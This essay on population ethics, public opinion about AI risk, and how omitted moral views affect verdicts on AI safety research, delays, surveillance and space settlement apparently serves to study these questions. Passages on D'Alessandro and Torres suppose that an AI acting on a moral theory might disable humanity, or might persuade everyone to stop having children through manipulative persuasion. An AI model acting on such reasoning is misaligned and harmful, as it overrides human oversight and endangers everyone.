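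Small changes in wording can also produce very different results. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a population had to be happy for its existence to be good, specifying that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average answer was 62 per cent, or about three happy people for every two unhappy ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a related finding that people would want roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before pressing a button to create a new world. The Center, which campaigns against extreme suffering, infers that the public might oppose settling space if some settlers would suffer, though it would like to see research that asks directly.

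These studies make it doubtful that the public would agree with either side of the philosophers' debate, but I don't think we can infer the public's own theory of population from them.

### Fear of AI and reasons for it

Opinion polls show much more agreement when the questions are only about fear. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of American surveys, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported in October that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow.

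These polls support the claim that worry about AI isn't confined to effective altruists, but they don't show that the public shares effective altruists' reasons. A grandmother who fears for her grandchildren, a Catholic who believes that human life is sacred and a total utilitarian thinking about future lives in distant galaxies could all tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Someone who tells AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast might say so because they expect to lose their job.

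When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate possible reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular were that it would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. None of these reasons assumes that a larger population is better. This kind of agreement is enough to test the robustness of the modest claim that preventing extinction is good. A government can't use it to decide how much healthcare to give up for a slightly lower risk of extinction, because people who agree that extinction is bad may disagree greatly about how bad it is.

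Surveys about future generations can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Responsibility to future generations* reports surveys in 34 countries in which people were concerned about future generations, even when this meant some loss for people alive now. Their concern was almost unrelated to political ideology, age or gender. *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, by Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, reports similar findings from Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most respondents said they would accept a lower standard of living so that people could live better in the future. But *How Much Do People Value Future Generations?*, which describes the data, reports that some of those who said they cared did not support public action to match.

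A person can want our descendants to live well without thinking there should be as many of them as possible. These surveys are evidence of concern for whoever will exist, but they don't support the idea that failing to create someone is a loss.

### What asking the public could repair

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to take part in decisions about existential risk through surveys and assemblies, and want policy recommendations to wait until a wider group of ordinary people approves them. They argue that humanity's future is a shared project, that diverse groups make better decisions, and that voters will refuse to be sacrificed for an abstract calculation.

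Their claim about better decisions relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In that model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. A varied group might therefore be better at predicting whether a safety measure will work. But people who disagree about whether future lives matter also disagree about what counts as a better solution, so the result doesn't apply to them.

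Consulting the public could help most where researchers have overlooked a concern or framed a question too narrowly. An assembly might raise a concern that no philosopher had listed, or ask why it was discussing research grants instead of whether companies should build the systems at all. A questionnaire is much less likely to do this. Coleman and colleagues' participants rated reasons that the researchers had written in advance, so an unlisted reason couldn't become popular. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) complain that earlier research on intergenerational ethics relied too heavily on Western political philosophy or moral psychology. They surveyed people in seven countries about twelve moral principles, but someone still had to choose those principles.

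Consultation would do less to correct skewed weights. If 60 per cent of people reject a moral view, it doesn't follow that the view has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, since they may never have thought about it or may share an error.

The people who organise a consultation can also influence its result. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) ran three studies with 8,775 participants, including a replication in five countries. Playing the leader of a committee that protected future generations made participants more concerned about people in the distant future, as did a short philosophical exercise about avoiding harm to later generations. An assembly that heard only from longtermists would probably become more longtermist, and other speakers could presumably shift its views in another direction. Its conclusions deserve more weight if people who disagree with each other choose the speakers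 together.

However, even a badly informed public has a claim to be heard. Consulting people like the farmer in Bangladesh answers the complaint that nobody asked them. The foundation's staff could not answer it by reading more.

### Two experiments with AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used an online platform called Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's statements. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across groups of people who tended to vote differently, and turned them into a written constitution for a model.

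About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each version, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias than the other and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

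This effect on a widely used product is real but small. The method also avoided the hardest moral disagreements. Participants were divided over statements that put the common good above individual rights and over statements that put individual liberty first, so neither kind entered the constitution. Rules that most people can accept are useful for a chatbot, but the excluded statements are at least as informative about which moral views a list has missed.

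The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, tried to deal with disagreement more directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, describes a study that asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Software asked participants about the values behind their answers, and then which of two values was wiser in that situation. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought its result was fair even if others had not chosen their value as the wisest.

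Participants' satisfaction is good evidence of whether they found a process fair, but much weaker evidence that it reached the right answer. In both experiments, the organisers chose the subject: how a chatbot should behave. They did not ask participants in either experiment what chance of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for better medicine, or who should decide. These questions are much closer to what Cremer and Kemp have in mind. All the participants were American, although people all over the world use these systems.

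### Who speaks for those who can't vote?

A fully representative process could still leave out interests that matter. Effective altruists are unusually likely to be vegetarian or vegan, so a random sample of the public would probably give farm animals less weight. If animals' suffering matters a great deal, replacing the community's values with the majority's would make the list worse in this respect. Cremer and Kemp's proposal offers animals little protection, because it describes the task as finding out what existing humans want.

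A commenter on the EA Forum made the same objection on behalf of future people. They may greatly outnumber us but have no votes in a democracy of the living, so the commenter thought it misleading to call a field undemocratic for paying them unusual attention. The objection has some force when we are deciding how much nuclear waste to leave behind, because somebody will have to live with it. It is much less clear that we wrong people by never creating them, and if we don't wrong them, nobody's vote is missing. We can't say how many votes future people deserve without first answering the question that divides total utilitarians from their opponents.

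People alive today may also be less selfish than the objection assumes. In the Miami Herald, researchers described two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total, one about their own concern for future generations and the other about what they thought the average American believed. Respondents cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much others did. A public discussion could correct that mistake. Politicians who share it may be more timid than their voters would like.

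An assembly could appoint some of its members to speak for animals or for people not yet born, but it would then have to tell them what to ask for. One member speaking for future people might want whoever is alive in 500 years to have clean air and a working democracy, while another might want there to be as many people as possible to enjoy them.

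## When a missing moral view reverses the verdict on an AI plan

A moral view that a foundation leaves off its list may lead to the same verdict on a plan as the views on the list. Whether the omission matters depends on whether the missing view supports or opposes the plan, how strongly it does so, and how much credence it deserves.

### The reversal threshold

Suppose the views on a list value a plan at +10 on average, and a missing view values it at −40 on the same scale. These values are invented, like the others on this scale below. If someone gives the missing view credence *q* and shares the rest among the listed views in their old proportions, the new average is

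10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*,

which is negative when *q* is above 0.2. More generally, if the listed views see an average gain of *G* and the missing view sees a loss of *L*, the average turns negative when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A moral view that mildly objects to the plan, scoring it at −10, reverses the verdict only if it has more than 50 per cent credence, while a view that scores the plan at −400 needs only about 2.4 per cent.

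A plan fails a strict robustness test if it is bad on even one view, however little credence that view has. Averaging can therefore give a different verdict. With 10 per cent credence in the view on which the plan scores −40, the average is still +5, but the plan fails the robustness test.

A missing view can also change which of two plans ranks higher, even when both are good on every view. Suppose the first plan is worth +10 on the listed views and +1 on the missing view, while a second plan is worth +6 and +20. The second plan ranks higher once the missing view has more than about 17 per cent credence.

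The threshold requires a common scale, which several of the views below don't provide. For real plans, the threshold is mostly useful for working out what a critic would have to show.

### Research to stop AI from killing everyone

Assume that this research works as intended, and doesn't help a company release a dangerous system sooner.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the exclusion of people who might never be born. But they note that Finneron-Burns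 and Johann Frick, who also excludes them, both still think it would be wrong to cause extinction or fail to prevent it. An AI that killed everyone would do the kinds of harm that contractualists count, so safety research has positive value on their view too.

The grant may become a much lower priority, though. Many contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and refuse to add them up. The foundation's grant lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a million. A child with severe malaria may die without treatment, so the child has a much stronger complaint than any one of the eight billion people at risk from AI. A contractualist could approve of the grant and still treat the child first, although the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

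For a Kantian, a company that gambles with everyone's lives for its own purposes commits a serious wrong. Helping to prevent that wrong is usually only a matter of beneficence, so a Kantian would probably praise the foundation for making the grant but not think it was obliged to. The philosopher Hans Jonas was more demanding. He thought humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility, and concluded that we must never act in ways that destroy the possibility of future human life.

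Some philosophers add that humanity is valuable in itself, apart from the welfare of the people in it. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against relying on such additional values. If that is right, there is one less argument for the research, but preventing deaths is still a reason to do it.

Virtue-based and religious views can strongly support preventing human extinction. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, starts from Thomas Aquinas and reaches much the same conclusion as effective altruists without relying on the number of future people. Aquinas thought that our natural inclinations, including the inclination to have children, show God's plan for us. On this view, individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would fail in this duty completely and permanently.

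Riedener's second argument is about pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. If a technology we had built killed us all, we would have overestimated our mastery of it and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The third argument is that humans have a special dignity because they can know God. Riedener also rejects the reply that God would never let humanity die out. Christians haven't always agreed that humanity should continue. The Cathars, a medieval sect, thought having children was evil.

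The argument from pride could also change the priority. Someone who thinks the sin is building a machine we can't control may prefer that nobody build it, and may distrust research meant to make companies confident enough to go ahead.

The verdicts of views that put preventing suffering first are the hardest to predict. On such a view an empty world may be no loss, but an AI that killed everyone would not leave the world empty, and it might create suffering of its own, perhaps in digital minds. Suppose the research moves one percentage point of probability from a future that the AI controls to one that humans control. Leaving aside the pain of the deaths themselves, the research is good on this view if the AI's future would contain more suffering than ours, and bad if it would contain less. Someone who expects humans to take factory farming to other planets, and expects the AI to build nothing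 that can feel, would judge the research bad, while someone with the same ethics and the opposite expectations would judge it good. Rethink Priorities' list already includes negative utilitarianism, but a bad guess about the far future could still produce the wrong verdict.

On a few moral views, human extinction would be good. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, finds that most people who defend these views still oppose killing people to bring it about. David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, would accept extinction only if it happened because people stopped having them. The Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for someone to wipe out humanity with engineered diseases, is a rare exception.

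Torres does not think it would be bad in itself if there were no more people, and doubts that AI will kill us. But Torres supports efforts to prevent catastrophes because of the suffering and early deaths they would cause. So Torres, one of the best-known critics of effective altruism and longtermism, agrees with this plan's aim but rejects much of the moral argument usually made for it.

### When a rule against harm favours extinction

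D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that several popular deontological principles could lead a powerful AI to favour human extinction, or to be indifferent to it. This challenges an assumption critics sometimes make, that considering more deontological views would be better for humanity.

One such principle is that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them by the same amount. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If we may cause harm only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and in an ordinary life they aren't, then having children is wrong. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a life contains eight units of good for every unit of bad. Most of us would call that a very good life, but the principle would forbid creating it. Creating it would be permissible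 if harms counted only twice as much. D'Alessandro considers weakening the principle in this way, but points out that the closer harms and benefits are to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take the reasoning further in what they call the paralysis argument. Ordinary acts, such as driving to work, slightly change when other people conceive children, and so change which children exist. The driver therefore helps cause every harm in those children's lives. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, the safest course is to do almost nothing. Mogensen and MacAskill offer this as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice. D'Alessandro thinks deontologists can answer this well by saying that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance.

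Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by appealing to consent. They argue that a child can't agree beforehand to the serious harms that come with being alive, and that never existing wrongs nobody.

Other deontologists deny that numbers matter. John Taurek held that many deaths are no worse than one, because nobody suffers the total. Some who share this view would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by numbers. D'Alessandro calculates that in a choice between extinction and the death of half the population, such a lottery would give odds of only two to one against extinction.

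An AI that thought it wrong to have children wouldn't necessarily harm anyone, since most deontologists oppose killing people to prevent wrongdoing. But if the AI expected people to use it to fill the galaxy with new minds, it might disable us now to avoid doing something worse later, or try to persuade us all to stop having children.

These dangers don't mean that deontologists want humanity to die out. D'Alessandro suspects that if a moral theory implied humanity should die out, most people would take that as strong evidence against the theory. An AI might lack that common sense and act on the conclusion anyway.

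These moral views may weaken the case for the foundation's grant, but they don't reverse it. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to have children would also condemn an AI that killed everyone, so the grant still looks good on that view. Someone who agrees with Taurek would also approve of the grant, but would see no more reason to save eight billion people than to save one, and so might rank it no higher than almost any other life-saving work. A missing view is more likely to reverse the verdict on a plan to make AI safe by giving it a moral theory. D'Alessandro's examples suggest that this plan could be very dangerous, though it may look good to anyone who assumes that moral behaviour is safe.

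D'Alessandro thinks we should choose safety over morality in an AI when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because we can usually reverse a precaution but not extinction. He also discusses Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and fair-minded aliens concluding that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist them out of loyalty to our own kind. None of the lists described earlier includes this loyalty, which would count firmly in favour of preventing extinction.

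### Delaying advanced AI

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Delaying AI therefore harms people too, and the choice of moral view matters a great deal for them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. In its simplest model they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Should launching it kill everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy still rises when

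(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. His equations imply that life expectancy is highest if we launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

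where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe is falling.

For simplicity, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at one in forty, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual figure is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day, and using it makes a large difference.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at launch, with Bostrom's death rate | Risk at launch, with today's death rate |
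|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

Today's death rate understates how many people would die during a long wait, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, correcting one number cuts the acceptable risk by about two thirds without changing the moral view.

Bostrom's later models also account for impatience, better quality of life and dislike of risk. In these models, the best plan is often to move quickly until AI is capable enough to launch, then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from testing the actual system. Giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A critic who adds a view about justice in the hope of favouring caution may therefore strengthen the case for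 launching sooner. But this argument depends on the poor actually receiving the new medicines, and Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who benefits most.

Total utilitarianism can reverse the verdict. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and the new medicines would have saved everyone who dies during that year. The delay then leads to 62 million deaths and saves 8 million present lives in expectation, so anyone who counts only people alive today would oppose it. If 10^14 future lives are also at stake, the delay saves 100 billion of them in expectation, so total utilitarians would strongly support it.

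LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its narrow moral basis. One complained that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as the world not ending or living in a world they understand. Another compared the paper to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care whom they kill. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'" and is worth studying separately.

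I think that is a fair defence of the paper as an analysis of one view. Somebody has to work out what each delegate would say, and a parliament of total utilitarians would hardly have noticed the people who die waiting. But an argument from one view can't show that an early launch is best overall, and the surgery comparison makes it easy to forget this. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

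A reader also raised a narrow question in the comments that a better list wouldn't answer. They asked why the paper treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, when it could save many of the same people. Bostrom agreed that better medicine for ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile.

The calculation also leaves out consent. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. A defender of speed could answer that cancer patients haven't consented to a delay. Many deontologists would reject the comparison. They consider it worse to kill people than to fail to save them, so on their view an early launch needs permission in a way that waiting does not.

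Neither a quick launch nor a long delay is good on every serious moral view, so a strict robustness test rules out both, even though one of them has to happen.

Proposals made in 2026 differ greatly in how long they would make people wait. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, suggested in November that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If that delayed new medicines by 90 days, about 15 million people would die in the meantime. Even if the medicines would have saved all of them, the wait would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.2 percentage points. A permanent ban is much harder to justify on the same view, because it would give up the cures altogether.

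A pause can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that people remain exposed to existing AI systems while a laboratory waits. In its simplest case, waiting another month is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm later than it adds now.

Much of the public argument is about facts, such as how other countries would respond to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines the objection that a country has an incentive to keep building while others stop. It also cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Someone can share that wish and still oppose a pause because they expect China to ignore it, and considering more moral views won't settle whether that expectation is correct.

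But how much risk to accept is partly a moral question. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

### Surveillance to prevent a catastrophe

Bostrom mentions, as one risk of a pause, that enforcing it might take a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. His earlier paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a case for considering such control. According to *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, the paper's idea is that innovation happens largely by trial and error and creates increasingly catastrophic risks, which we have no reliable way to avoid. If a few people with a cheap AI tool could destroy civilisation, the police might have to watch everyone to stop them. Bostrom argues that this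 possibility should affect how we weigh the risks and benefits of surveillance, but he does not recommend it outright.

Suppose that constant surveillance of everyone would lower the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point. With 10^14 future lives at stake, a total utilitarian would expect it to save a trillion lives and would accept a great deal of intrusion. On a person-affecting view, the expected saving would be 80 million lives. If surveillance also made eight billion lives 1 per cent worse on average, that loss would cancel the whole benefit on the person-affecting view.

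Views centred on rights or freedom lead to a different objection. Nearly everyone under surveillance would be innocent, and few would have agreed to it. Political philosophers in the republican tradition think people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a surveillance agency would wrong the people it watched even if it never misbehaved. A contractualist would ask who bears the heaviest burden. Dissidents and unpopular minorities have more to fear from the police than most people do, and could reasonably reject a scheme that gave them no protection.

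Even libertarians might accept some surveillance. D'Alessandro mentions hobbyists who engineer deadly viruses in their garages as a difficult case for libertarians. Many libertarians agree that rights must be overridden in some such cases, but it is unclear which of their principles would justify this without justifying far more infringements.

Gaps in a list of moral views could do the most damage in judging this surveillance plan. Rethink Priorities' write-up includes nine worldviews but omits libertarianism and contractualism, both of which would support an objection that consequentialists might underrate. If the listed views put surveillance at +10 and the missing ones put it at −40, the verdict reverses once the missing views have just over 20 per cent credence in total. Nearly a third of academic philosophers favour deontology, so giving that much credence to views centred on rights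 would not be eccentric. It is harder to say whether −40 is a fair figure, and many deontologists would refuse to give one.

Total utilitarians could reject the plan too. If surveillance raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by two percentage points, and such a tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the plan's expected gain would disappear. Cremer and Kemp warn that a response to one disaster can cause another, and their warning applies here even if the moral theory stays the same.

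There are also options between watching everyone and doing nothing. Bostrom suggests in a 2026 paper that inspectors could check whether the largest AI data centres are idle during an agreed pause. A company has a much weaker claim to privacy in its data centre than a person has in their bedroom, so inspection could be acceptable on many views that condemn mass surveillance. It wouldn't stop a hobbyist with a laptop, but it might remove much of the danger while violating far fewer people's rights.

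### A posthuman future in space

Besides preventing a disaster, some people hope to steer the future towards posthumans or digital minds who will settle the galaxy. That goal depends on moral assumptions that many people don't share.

The word "humanity" can hide the disagreement. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, humanity could survive even if an AI killed us all and took our place. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. The paper *‘Humanity’* finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the term means. Two people might both say that we should prevent human extinction even though one wants to preserve our species and the other is working to replace it.

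Total utilitarians have a strong reason to favour settling space if the new lives would be happy. People who hold a person-affecting view would count none of those lives as a gain, though they could support long life and enhancement for people alive now who want them. Someone who thinks harms count much more than benefits might regard creating trillions of people as a moral disaster. Those who put preventing suffering first would ask how many of the new minds would suffer, and whether anyone could help them at such a distance.

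Religious and conservative views may object to the goal itself. A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's paper wrote that many people who want humanity to survive are repelled by superintelligence and biological immortality, and think of Icarus or the Tower of Babel. One comment doesn't show how common the reaction is. But Riedener's argument about pride may explain why a Christian who strongly supports preventing extinction might oppose an attempt to become posthuman. Riedener leaves aside cases in which another kind of intelligence replaces us.

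People close to effective altruism also disagree about this plan. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill imagined a very happy and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. He compared it with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a similar society 20 times the size. A total utilitarian should take the gamble, because its expected value is twice that of the smaller society. MacAskill thought something was wrong with that choice.

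We can now add a view on which a larger society is no better than a smaller one. If the smaller society is worth 1, the gamble gains 1 on total utilitarianism and loses 0.9 on the new view, so reversing the verdict requires about 53 per cent credence in the new view. If the larger society were 2,000 times the size of the smaller one, it would require more than 99.5 per cent. This is a common problem with averaging across moral views when one of them values enormous populations.

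Tyler John, another participant, called attempts to change the long-run course of the future "longterm power grabs" by people with a certain set of values, though he admitted this was cynical and oversimplified. The description fits some plans better than others. A group that works to keep many futures possible takes less power from other people than one that designs AI systems to pursue its own idea of the best future. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman could support the first group and would have good reason to fear the second.

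### What the agreement covers

Four plans are too few to prove a general rule, but support was broadest for preventing AI from killing everyone. It was weaker for long delays and surveillance, which place heavy burdens on living people, and weakest for the posthuman future, because its aim conflicts with many moral views.

MacAskill expects the same division in public support. American government agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. From this he calculated that Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could be used to estimate what people would pay to avoid extinction. MacAskill also thought that hardly anyone cares how we use resources outside the solar system, and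 that in some cases what people want would conflict with what is best. If he is right, people who want to steer the far future can't assume that the public's support for preventing extinction extends to their aims.

Nearly every view considered here condemns killing everyone, but they disagree about whether humanity must continue. Finneron-Burns sees no obvious contractualist objection to everybody freely deciding to have no children. But the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

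AI could make this disagreement matter in practice. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years without any violent deaths. Torres would presumably not object if the arguments were good and nobody felt coerced. D'Alessandro thinks it could still be a tragedy, because people may not be choosing freely when a machine is extraordinarily persuasive. This outcome would not break a safety team's promise if the team had promised only to stop AI from killing people.
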